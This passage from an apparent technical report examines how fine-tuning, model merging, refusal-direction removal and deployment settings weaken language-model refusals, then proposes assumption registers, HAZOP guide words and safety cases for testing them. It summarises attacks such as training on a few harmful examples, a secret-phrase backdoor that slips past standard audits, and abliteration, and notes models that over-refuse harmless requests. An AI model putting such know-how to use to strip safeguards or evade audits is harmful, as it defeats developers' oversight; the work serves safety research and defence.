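| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used before and after training. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples passed OpenAI's moderation tool, so screening customers' data for harmful content would not have caught them. The figures for the obedience examples are the highest from several lengths of training.

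Harmless data damaged safety much less than harmful data did, but a customer who uses harmless data has no reason to expect any damage. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Mixing in 500 safety examples lowered the rate only to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a secret phrase and to refuse them otherwise. The model gave the worst kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it. A provider that tests customers' models with a standard set of requests would measure only the 4.2% rate and pass a model that should fail.

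The problem has persisted in newer models. Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on 22 ordinary datasets covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The fine-tuned models they held out for testing gave harmful replies to between 19% and 31% of harmful requests. They then attached a small network that reads a model's internal states and answers harmful requests with a refusal. This cut the rate to below 1% and changed accuracy on the intended tasks by less than one point on average. The fine-tuned weights don't change, so the protection lasts only while the operator keeps the network attached.

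### Models that other people have published

Researchers usually study models they fine-tuned themselves, but in *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined models that other people published on Hugging Face. Their census found about 2,700 derivatives of four small models. They filtered these by keyword, had a language model rate the documentation, and chose a varied set by hand. The main audit compared seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B with the developer's own chat model for each, using 15 public tests.

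On a 100-point safety scale, the seven Llama versions scored an average of 3.1 points below Meta's chat model, ranging from 6.2 points above it to 14.2 points below. Han and Takahashi report an average of 4.9 points below because they also count the base model, which has had no chat training. The four Qwen versions were 0.7 points safer on average, ranging from 18.5 points safer to 13.5 points less safe.

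All four Qwen versions refused more harmless requests than the original, a separate problem that the Qwen average doesn't show. Their scores on that measure fell by an average of 20.1 points. The version with the largest gain in safety also had the largest fall, at 29.7 points, so it may simply have been refusing more of everything.

A model's description was also a poor guide to its safety. One publisher had deliberately removed the refusals from a version of Llama, yet that version scored only 1.9 points lower on safety than Meta's model. The researchers selected well-documented models and included some that were intentionally unsafe, so their averages do not estimate how safe a typical download is. The wide spread in scores is more useful, because it means a company cannot assume that a fine-tuned version has inherited the original's safety score.

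### Training a model to reason

Reasoning training is a larger change than most customers make. Latif and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through two training sequences that started from the same base model. One produced the Instruct model, which answers directly, and the other produced the Think model, which reasons before answering. The table gives the percentage of final answers on two tests that a judge marked as unsafe.

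| Olmo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, finished | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Think was less safe than Instruct at both stages. But the two sequences used different data and objectives, so the gap does not isolate the effect of learning to reason. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both sequences, and the finished Instruct model was less safe than it had been after supervised fine-tuning. A developer therefore cannot assume that an intermediate version's safety score applies to the released model.

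Ai2 also published experimental versions trained only by reinforcement learning, without the usual supervised stage. Their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3%, for a version trained to follow instructions, to 55.7%, for a version trained on general tasks. The latter rate was higher than the base model's.

The researchers then tried to repair VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model made by further training Qwen2.5-3B. Each model replied eight times to each of 200 harmful requests, and the judge marked 10.5% of Qwen's replies and 15.4% of VibeThinker's as unsafe. The repair made small random changes to VibeThinker's weights and moved them towards the versions that scored well on 30 training requests, while a penalty kept them close to their starting values. The unsafe rate fell to 9.9%, and accuracy on a mathematics test went from 93.0% to 92.5%. The same Claude model judged the replies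 in training and in the final test, so the repaired model may partly have learned that judge's preferences.

### Merging and distillation

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest form, each new weight is a weighted average:

w = λ·w₁ + (1 − λ)·w₂

Setting λ to 0.5 puts the merged weights halfway between the originals, but the merged model's behaviour may not be halfway between theirs, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Merging a safe model with an unsafe one could therefore preserve nearly all the refusals or very few of them. In Beam's case, the merge removed only a small share of the refusals.

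Zong and colleagues provide evidence on why the result is hard to predict. In each of two pairs of models, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into one without safety training. A model's two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. From each of three tests, the researchers used up to 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other complied with.

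In the first pair, copying all the MLP weights restored 19, 17 and 27 refusals out of 30 on the three tests, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. In the second pair, the MLP weights restored 21, 4 and 17, and the attention weights restored 5, 0 and 0. When the researchers copied the MLP weights a few layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 always helped most at the start.

Copying a selection of layers from the safe model often worked better than copying the full set, and in five of six searches, adding another group of layers reduced refusals at some point. In the first pair, copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests. These are small tests on two pairs of models, but they are a good reason to run new tests on a merged model.

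Distillation replaces the weights altogether. The new model will refuse only if the training replies contain refusals or if it had already learned to refuse. The earlier experiments with chat templates showed that training can remove existing refusals, even when all the training data is harmless.

### The refusal direction

Someone can remove a model's refusals by retraining it on harmful answers, or by a second method that needs neither harmful answers nor training. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) discovered the second method while studying how 13 open chat models refuse, and they describe it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*.

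A model's internal state at each token is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. As in the distillation experiments, the refusal direction is the difference between the average states for harmful and harmless requests. Any internal state has a component along this direction, just as any position on a map has a north-south component.

To test whether the component causes refusals or merely accompanies them, the researchers removed it, and the models stopped refusing most of 100 harmful requests. They also added it while the models processed harmless requests, which the models then refused. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A permanent change to the weights can have exactly the same effect as removing the component while the model runs. This change has little effect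 on other abilities, so it is hard to notice in ordinary use.

The system prompt made a large difference to some of the altered models. The altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful replies to 22.6% of HarmBench requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Llama-2 70B, the rates were 4.4% and 62.9%. The prompt made little difference to the altered Qwen 7B, which gave harmful replies to 79.2% of requests with it and 74.8% without it. A developer who tested the altered Llama-2 models only with the default prompt would have concluded that most refusals had survived, but anyone who can edit the weights can just as easily delete the prompt.

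Later findings are more complicated. *Minionese* (2026) reviews two studies from 2025. One found that refusal depends on families of directions rather than a single one. The other separated a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing, which fits the evidence from prefills that a model can detect harm and still comply. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and admissions that the model lacked an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Removing a direction left some components of refusal in place.

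The refusal direction helps explain why small edits can have large effects, but it is a poor auditing tool. Han and Takahashi measured how far the direction had moved in each published fine-tune. Its cosine similarity with the original ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 in the Llama family, and was only weakly related to how much the model's scores had fallen. Some models scored much worse even though their direction had hardly moved.

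### What a model can do without its refusals

If people can remove refusals, the risk of releasing a model depends on what it knows and can do without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a way to measure this. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and define a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = A × C

where A is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about subjects relevant to weapons, and C is the share of dangerous requests that it complies with. The safety gap is the value of E after someone removes the safeguards minus the value before.

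The researchers tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and, for all but the largest model, by removing the refusal direction. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, and the altered ones with up to 95%. The changes barely affected accuracy. Safety training had taught these models to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them.

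Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at both sizes, the gap would be 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The original models' refusal rates do not show this difference.

E is a rough proxy. A model that guessed every answer would get about 25% of four-option questions right, so its E would be about 0.24 if it complied with 95% of requests. In most cases, fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, which the multiple-choice score did not reflect. Removing the refusal direction did not cause this drop.

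Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build such a model from scratch. Further reinforcement learning cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering general ability. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on hacking challenges.

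The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's four biology tests and lower on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Training on hacking had little effect. The original model had never refused hacking tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management. No version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges.

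The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the altered model stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold in both areas. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the paper lists several reasons the tests might have underestimated the model, including small training sets and simple tools. The study is still a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, because it measures the model that a capable attacker would use.

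Part of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests, so the release would add little risk. But Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single one looking like a large step.

### Attempts to make safety survive

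Tamper-resistant training tries to find weights that stay safe when someone modifies them. If w is the original set of weights and Δ is a change that an attacker can afford to make, the developer wants

H(w + Δ) ≤ ε for every Δ within the attacker's budget

where H is the harm rate. In one common approach, training repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attack fails.

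A claim that a safeguard resists every attack is hard to verify, because a test can try only some attacks, and the safeguard may resist those because its developer trained against similar ones. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a 2024 re-examination of two prominent methods, TAR and RepNoise, which found that fine-tuning with slightly different settings could remove safeguards described as tamper-resistant. Such a claim therefore needs tests by people who are free to choose and tune new attacks, with a stated budget. Even then, the result is an upper limit on the safeguard's strength.

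Another approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and cannot reveal it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, and filtering did not harm their unrelated abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less well if an attacker can connect the model to a search tool.

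Removing only part of the data may achieve much less. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse, then compared them. o4-mini has similar general ability, but its training data had not had the same reduction. The two models had similar biology scores, presumably because a model can learn most of the same facts from the half that remains.

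Filtering does not make refusals harder to remove, either. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) removed the refusal direction from versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained with different safety measures. The version trained only on data rated as safe lost many of its refusals. The most resistant version combined filtering with harmful passages rewritten as educational text, labels marking harmful content, and examples of refusals. The test used only 50 harmful requests per model. It also counted refusals without checking whether the answers contained anything dangerous, and a filtered model that stops refusing may have little dangerous information to give.

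A developer who discovers a specific bad behaviour may also want to remove it and keep it from returning when customers train the model further. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two kinds of model that had been deliberately taught to misbehave. One kind cheated on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint. The other, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to many kinds of unrelated questions.

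The PEARL method starts some training replies partway through a recorded example of the bad behaviour and rewards the model for recovering. It extends the practice of training models on harmful openings that turn into refusals. In the version of gpt-oss that had learned to cheat, planted hints turned 70.3% of otherwise correct answers into the planted wrong ones. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered this rate to 5.9%, and PEARL lowered it to 2.0%. The rate was 26.1% for the model before it learned to cheat.

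The researchers then trained the repaired models again, either on the data that had caused the problem or on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. In most cases, the behaviour returned least after PEARL. The exception was Qwen3-4B, the smaller of the two models, in which ordinary fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against a large amount of retraining on the cheating data. PEARL's advantage was clearest when the bad behaviour was broad and had no identifiable trigger. Refusals of harmful requests are similarly broad, but the researchers did not test them, and their retraining was much milder than the attack OpenAI simulated.

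### Whether a host serves the released weights

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies. Such a company may compress the weights to save money, fine-tune them or substitute a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the output text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes. A tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the released weights, collects several replies from each, and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

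Their preferred test uses the maximum mean discrepancy. Let k(x, y) measure how similar two replies are, let x and x′ be replies from the service, and let y and y′ be replies from the trusted copy. Then

D = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

If the distributions are the same, replies from different sources are on average as similar as replies from the same source, and D is close to zero. Suppose similarity averages 0.6 within each source but 0.5 between them. D is then 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.2. The tester compares this value with what chance alone would produce.

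The test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time, using an average of ten replies per prompt. When it was applied to 31 commercial services offering Llama models in 2024, 11 of them produced output that differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Those results are too old to describe any company today, but a customer can repeat the test without the provider's help.

The test can detect a difference but can't identify its cause, which could be compression, another decoding rule or a faulty template. The altered service might be safer or less safe than the original. A pass applies only to the prompts tested. Two models can answer everyday questions almost identically and still differ on harmful requests, as the model with the secret phrase did, so a customer concerned about refusals should include harmful requests in the test.

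## How to list the assumptions before release

A developer can test its deployment assumptions only after writing them down. Developers already state some of them in the model cards and system cards they publish with new models. To find the rest, a developer can trace the model's inputs, compare configurations, and use two methods from chemical engineering and military planning.

### What developers already state

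OpenAI prescribes a chat template called harmony for its open-weight gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls correct use of the format critical, but only for the models' "best capabilities". None of the card's safety tables compares harmony with a missing or different template. The card gives capability scores for low, medium and high reasoning effort, but its safety tables give only one figure for each model.

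OpenAI's gpt-oss model card links one deployment condition to a safety result. Companies that host gpt-oss can let customers add instructions to every prompt, which could weaken the guardrails, so OpenAI trained the models to give system instructions priority. In tests where users tried to extract a system prompt, the larger model passed 83%, compared with 99% for OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI concludes that a system message may be a weaker defence against jailbreaks in gpt-oss than in o4-mini. It also warns that some businesses will need extra safeguards to match the protection built into its hosted models.

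Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a hosted model, gives safety results under two sets of conditions. The table shows the percentage of replies or conversations that Anthropic judged harmless or appropriate.

| Test | API, no system prompt | claude.ai, with its system prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single harmful requests | 96.3 | 98.5 |
| Longer conversations on child safety | 86 | 99 |
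| Longer conversations on suicide and self-harm | 69 | 90 |

Anthropic credits the system prompt with the improvement, but the prompt may not account for the whole gap, because the app always uses reasoning while the API results combine replies with and without it. According to the card, the app's prompt was a "near-final" version, the single requests came in seven languages, and the production filters and monitoring were off. Anthropic advises developers who use the API to add safeguards comparable to the prompt if minors or malicious users may be present.

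A customer who overlooks such conditions can miss a safety fix. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had become worse at handling some conversations about self-harm, and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed this and some child-safety problems. In later tests for the Opus 5 card, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 96% of the longer self-harm conversations in the app but only 58% through the API.

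Most open-weight models come with much less information. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. They found that 498 had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. Many safety sections only warned that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how it was tested or when its safety gets worse. More popular models did not have better documentation. The researchers measured the documentation's depth by counting safety keywords, including general words such as "capabilities" and "environment", so the counts probably overstate how much the cards cover.

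Chae and colleagues propose a template for a separate safety card, which states that the results apply only to one release. The template's checklist of "deployment assumptions" includes "no rate limiting or monitoring" and the expectation that users will fine-tune the model. These are predictions about what will happen to the model, not conditions that a safety result depends on. A developer needs both the predictions and the conditions, because the predictions indicate which conditions will fail. The template also lists "known unknowns", such as untested languages and tools, but has no field for the chat template or the sampling settings used in the tests.

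### Tracing the inputs

A model's reply depends only on what reaches the model, its weights and the software that runs it. A developer can therefore work backwards from those:

1. Record a real request from each route by which people use the model, including the exact tokens, the sampling settings and a fingerprint of the weights file.
2. Mark who wrote each stretch of tokens and who chose each setting.
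3. Ask who else could have changed it along the way, and whether the developer would notice.
4. Write each answer as a condition, such as "only our server can write the system message".

It is important to record the tokens themselves, because other code can add text to a prompt, as happened with Grok in July 2025.

The developer should repeat the trace whenever the interface changes. For example, OpenAI's developer guide for GPT-6 Astra describes tools that return results while the model keeps working. Users can send new instructions partway through a task, and software can change the reasoning effort mid-conversation. A safety test that scripts the whole conversation before the model starts its reply would cover none of these features.

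Security engineers routinely map how data moves through a system. The four steps proposed here adapt that practice to safety fine-tuning.

### Comparing configurations line by line

The developer makes a table with a row for each setting and separate columns for safety training, the safety test and each planned deployment. If a deployment differs from the test in any row, an assumption has failed, even without an attacker. If the test differs from training, the test score may still be valid, but the difference could explain a poor result.

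Outsiders can make part of this comparison for Olmo 3 because Ai2 published its settings, which show that the template for release differs slightly from the one for training and evaluation. The comparison can also correct wrong guesses about which version of a model the developer tested. OpenAI did the later training of gpt-oss with over 90% of the weights already compressed to about four bits, so the compressed version is the original, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a departure from a tested 16-bit version.

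This method can only compare settings that somebody has included, and few developers would think to add a row for batching, for instance. Tracing the inputs first gives a better set of rows. Engineers often compare configurations to find faults, but using the full comparison to find deployment assumptions is also a proposal.

### HAZOP guide words

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a way of finding out how an industrial plant could depart from its design. It originated at the British chemical company ICI, where in 1963 three people spent four months examining the design of a new plant. The team divides the plant into sections and lists the properties of each, such as flow and pressure. It then combines each property with guide words such as "none". For example, "none" and "flow" give "no flow", and the team asks what could cause that, what would follow and whether the existing safeguards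 are enough.

HAZOP has an international standard, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) adapts the method to systems that use machine learning. This report proposes extending it to the configuration of a chat model. Combining five guide words with the five components of a configuration gives the following deviations.

| Component | None | More | Less | Part of | Other than |
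|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | A bare request | An extra space at the end | A missing end-of-turn marker | Missing role labels | Another model's template |
| History | A first message | A very long conversation | Only the latest turns | A summary that omits a rule | Assistant turns written by the caller |
| System prompt | No prompt | Extra instructions from a customer | A shortened prompt | Missing safety lines | A hostile prompt |
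| Decoding rule | No randomness | A higher temperature | A lower temperature | A forced format that excludes some tokens | A faulty sampler |
| Weights | – | Extra weights added by fine-tuning | Fewer bits per weight | Pruned weights | A different model |

Many of these cells match problems researchers had already found, so the table is not evidence that the method would have predicted them. It does at least prompt a question few people would ask on their own. Lin and colleagues discovered the effect of an extra space by accident, but a team that applied "more" to the template could have thought to look for it.

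The choice of guide words limits what a team will find. None of these five covers timing, so the table misses tool results that arrive late. Adding "early" and "late" would help, but *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) points out that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that the results depend heavily on who takes part. The number of cases also grows quickly once a team considers combinations. The table's 24 single deviations form 230 pairs from different components, so a developer will have to choose which combinations to examine.

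### Assumption-based planning

Guide words produce a long, unranked list of assumptions. In assumption-based planning, the source of the term "load-bearing", planners start with a finished plan and look for the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if future events could easily overturn it.

Dewar describes five steps. The planner first identifies the plan's assumptions, then picks out the load-bearing and vulnerable ones. The third step is to choose signposts, which are warning signs that an assumption is failing. The last two are to plan shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In the dinner example, a weather forecast is a signpost for a plan to eat outside, phoning ahead for a table is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks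 down is a hedging action.

For a language model, the finished plan consists of the safety claim and the release plan. Before testing, the developer can only guess, from published results on similar models, which assumptions would force a change to the plan if they failed. The developer can more easily judge how vulnerable an assumption is to failing, because that depends mostly on who controls the assumed condition and how often it changes.

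Developers using this method also look for assumptions that their own planning creates. If a developer adds a filter to catch harmful replies, the product's safety may then depend on that filter running. If a blocked request goes to a fallback model, the developer is relying on that model's refusals too.

According to Dewar, a typical application finds one or two load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions that the planners had not noticed. In 2000, a manufacturing company's plans seemed to depend on the economy continuing to grow unusually fast. The head of planning was taken aback when the consultants pointed this out, and the market fell before the company had fully considered that growth might slow. Dewar is describing his experience with a method he developed, and he concedes that the number of surprises it prevents is hard to measure directly. Organisations have used assumption-based planning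 for decades, but applying it to safety fine-tuning is this report's proposal.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder is about to release a model through its own chat app, through an API for businesses, and as downloadable weights. Alder sent 1,000 harmful requests to its hosted service, each a single English message without images, and collected one reply to each. It measured a harm rate of 1%. The service ran the model with 16-bit weights, at a temperature of 0.7, and with reasoning turned on. It used Alder's template and system prompt, had no tools, and checked replies with a filter.

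Alder now lists each of these conditions as a row in an assumption register. The row records who could break the condition under each way of using the model. "Operator" means whoever runs the downloaded model.

| Row | Condition in the safety test | Chat app | API | Downloaded weights |
|---:|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The template is Alder's, character for character | Alder, by mistake | Alder, by mistake | Operator, or anyone who repackages the file |
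| 2 | Users cannot write special tokens | Alder, through a wrong setting | Alder, through a wrong setting | Operator, through a wrong setting |
| 3 | No false assistant turns are in the history | Alder, when it shortens long chats | Customer | Operator |
| 4 | Alder's system prompt is present and unchanged | Alder | Customer | Operator |
| 5 | The temperature is 0.7 | Alder | Customer, within Alder's limits | Operator |
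| 6 | Each request gets one try | User | User or customer | User or operator |
| 7 | Reasoning is on | Alder | Customer | Operator |
| 8 | The weights are the tested 16-bit version | Alder | Alder | Operator, or anyone who repackages the file |
| 9 | Requests are in English | User | User or customer | User or operator |
| 10 | Requests contain no images | User | User or customer | User or operator |
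| 11 | The conversation is one message long | User | User or customer | User or operator |
| 12 | The model has no tools | Alder, if it adds web search | Customer | Operator |
| 13 | A filter checks every reply | Alder | Alder | Already false: the files contain no filter |

Row 13 is the most important finding because Alder measured its 1% harm rate with the filter running, so it cannot claim that rate for the downloadable version. Alder doesn't know whether the filter blocked a handful of harmful replies or hundreds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 avoids this problem in its agent tests, which ran without the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

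The assumptions in rows 6 and 9 to 11 will be false almost as soon as people start using the app. Some users will ask again after a refusal, write in Spanish, send a photograph of a page or talk for an hour. Language and images are part of the request, not the configuration, but listing them here ensures that somebody is responsible for testing them. Alder can restrict some of these uses, for example by rejecting images, but it could not reasonably end every conversation after one message.

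Row 3 needs a different explanation for each route. In the app, Alder stores the conversation, so a user cannot forge a turn, but a faulty summary could still misstate what the model said. API customers supply their own transcripts, so they can forge turns, but Alder could prevent this by storing those conversations itself. Alder cannot stop someone who has downloaded the weights from forging turns.

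The full register also has columns for whether Alder thinks the model's safe behavior depends on the condition, how Alder tested this, what the result was and what Alder did next. For row 4 on the API, Alder would write that the assumption could easily fail because customers often supply their own prompt or none. It would add that safe behavior probably depends on the prompt, because prompts have had large effects on other models. The planned test is to send the same requests without the prompt. Alder leaves the last two columns empty until it has run that test.

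People outside Alder can break every condition for the downloadable version, so vulnerability hardly helps to rank the conditions. Alder can instead start with the changes that ordinary users are most likely to make without meaning harm, such as running compressed weights with no system prompt or filter. It should assume that someone will deliberately remove the refusals, and judge the release by what the model could then do.

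### Assumptions in a safety case

The register lists conditions but doesn't show how they support the claim that the model is safe. A safety case does this through a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Safety cases are common in older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) requires a case to include its assumptions and the conditions under which the argument is valid.

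Many safety cases take the form of a diagram in goal structuring notation. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lists the notation's six building blocks: goals, strategies, solutions, context, assumptions and justifications. In Alder's case, the top goal might be "the API gives harmful replies to at most 2% of harmful requests". The strategy is to argue from test results, and the solution, which in this notation means a piece of evidence, is the test report. A context node identifies the requests and the judge. An assumption node attached to the strategy records that Alder's system prompt is present.

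Anyone reviewing the diagram can see that this assumption has no evidence beneath it. If Alder tests the API without the prompt and still gets an acceptable rate, it can delete the node and cite the new result. If it instead adds the prompt on its own server, the assumption becomes a goal that needs evidence, such as a check that the prompt reached the model in every request. *Safety case template for frontier AI* also recommends writing down defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. One defeater for Alder's claim is that customers can replace the system prompt.

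*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as a document that developers maintain from early development until they retire the system. They should maintain the register for just as long, because an update to the app or API can add an assumption or change who controls one. Assumption nodes are established practice in safety cases, but linking each one to a row in a register is this report's own proposal.

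### The completeness objection

No developer can prove that its list is complete. An assumption that nobody has thought of will be missing from both the register and the tests. Dewar writes that a planner cannot hope to identify every way a plan could fail. Testing doesn't remove the problem either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in its discussion of alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

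A list of assumptions can be nearly complete if its categories are broad. Anything that affects a text model's reply has to act through the input tokens, the weights, the arithmetic that combines them, the choice of each output token, or the processing of the finished text. A developer that controls its own server can account for all of these, but each can vary in an unlimited number of ways. For example, the input tokens could contain any possible conversation, and no list can include every kind of conversation that might matter.

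Two teams working separately could get a rough idea of how much they have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 assumptions and the other finds 18, with 12 in common. Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate the size of an animal population:

estimated total = 20 × 18 ÷ 12 = 30

Together the teams have found 26, so by this estimate about four are missing. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every assumption is equally easy to find, but neither is likely. Both teams will tend to notice the obvious assumptions and overlook the same obscure ones, so the real number missing is probably higher. This use of the estimate is only a suggestion, and a small gap is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete.

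A developer can also state explicitly that its register of assumptions is complete, so that a critic who thinks of a missing one has a specific claim to challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". The report concerns much broader risks than refusals, but the same practice would work for a register.

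Even a partial list lets a developer test and lock the conditions it contains, and lets customers check whether their product meets them. Other people can also add to it. Dewar suggests presenting the list with the caveat that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, and reports that outsiders often then spot a critical one the planners had missed. After an incident, the list can help the developer work out whether it had missed the relevant assumption or had listed it and failed to act.

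A long register can also create false confidence. Chae and colleagues discuss "safetywashing", in which an organisation discloses information that makes it look careful without making its product safer. A register with 200 untested rows could easily have that effect. Alder would learn more from testing the system prompt and the filter than from adding another 50 rows.

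## How to test whether safety depends on an assumption

To test whether safety depends on an assumption, a developer sends the same harmful requests in the standard configuration c₀ and in c_A, where only that assumption fails, and compares the rise in the harm rate with the margin δ. The experiment is simple to run, but the result is easy to misread because it can also reflect chance, the judge's errors, a general loss of ability, or the model's response to signs that it is being tested.

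### The basic experiment

The developer should choose the requests, the judge and the margin before seeing any results. Alternating between the two configurations is better than finishing one before starting the other, since a hosted model may change partway through. The developer should save the exact tokens that reach the model, to confirm that the intended change took effect and nothing else changed. The judge labels each reply as a refusal, a harmful reply or neither, without knowing which configuration produced it.

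Suppose Alder sends 300 harmful requests through its API, once with its system prompt and once without, and the model refuses 285 (95%) with the prompt and 264 (88%) without it.

| | Refused without the prompt | Not refused without the prompt | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refused with the prompt | 260 | 25 | 285 |
| Not refused with the prompt | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 264 | 36 | 300 |

A paired comparison looks at the two replies to each request. The 271 requests with the same outcome both times cancel out, so the difference comes from the 25 refusals that the model lost and the four that it gained:

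difference = (25 − 4) ÷ 300 = 7.0 percentage points

standard error = √(25 + 4 − (25 − 4)² ÷ 300) ÷ 300 ≈ 1.75 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 3.6 to 10.4 points. If Alder had used a different set of 300 requests in each configuration and got the same two refusal rates, the interval would have been wider, from 2.6 to 11.4 points, because one set might have been harder than the other.

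The definition of a load-bearing prompt uses the harm rate, so a drop in refusals is not enough to show that the prompt is load-bearing. Some of the lost refusals may have become harmless evasions. Suppose the judge finds three harmful replies with the prompt and 18 without it, and two requests produce harmful replies both times. Removing the prompt then raises the harm rate by 5.0 points, with an interval of 2.4 to 7.6. If δ is three points, the test is inconclusive because the interval includes δ, even though the whole interval for refusals lies above it. With the same proportions, Alder would need about 520 requests for the whole harm interval to lie above δ.

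Alder should also run the standard configuration twice, to see how many labels change by chance alone, as many did in Larsen's experiments.

### When the model gets worse at everything

A broken template or a very high temperature can make a model worse at every task. If the output becomes gibberish, a judge that looks for refusal phrases will count it as harmful and one that looks for usable harmful content will count it as safe, but neither result is strong evidence about refusals.

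The developer can check whether a change in configuration has damaged the model's general ability by sending harmless questions with known answers in both configurations. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 40% while the harm rate stays at 1%. The model may still be refusing harmful requests, or it may have become unable to give useful answers. A milder version of the change that leaves accuracy intact would be a better test.

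Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, show why the check matters. They first fine-tuned the open model Qwen-3.5-4B on safe replies, which lowered its harm rate from 43% to 35%. But its accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 28% to 17%, so the model may have become less harmful partly because it became less capable.

Entesari and Fazlyab then trained the model on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples and compared several ways of keeping it safe. Two existing methods held the harm rate at about 35%, but the model solved only 14% of the problems. With their own method, the harm rate was 36% and the model solved 27%. They argue that such existing methods appear safer because they degrade the model. But the model had solved only 17% before this training, so the two methods may mostly have stopped it from learning.

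### What a clean result allows

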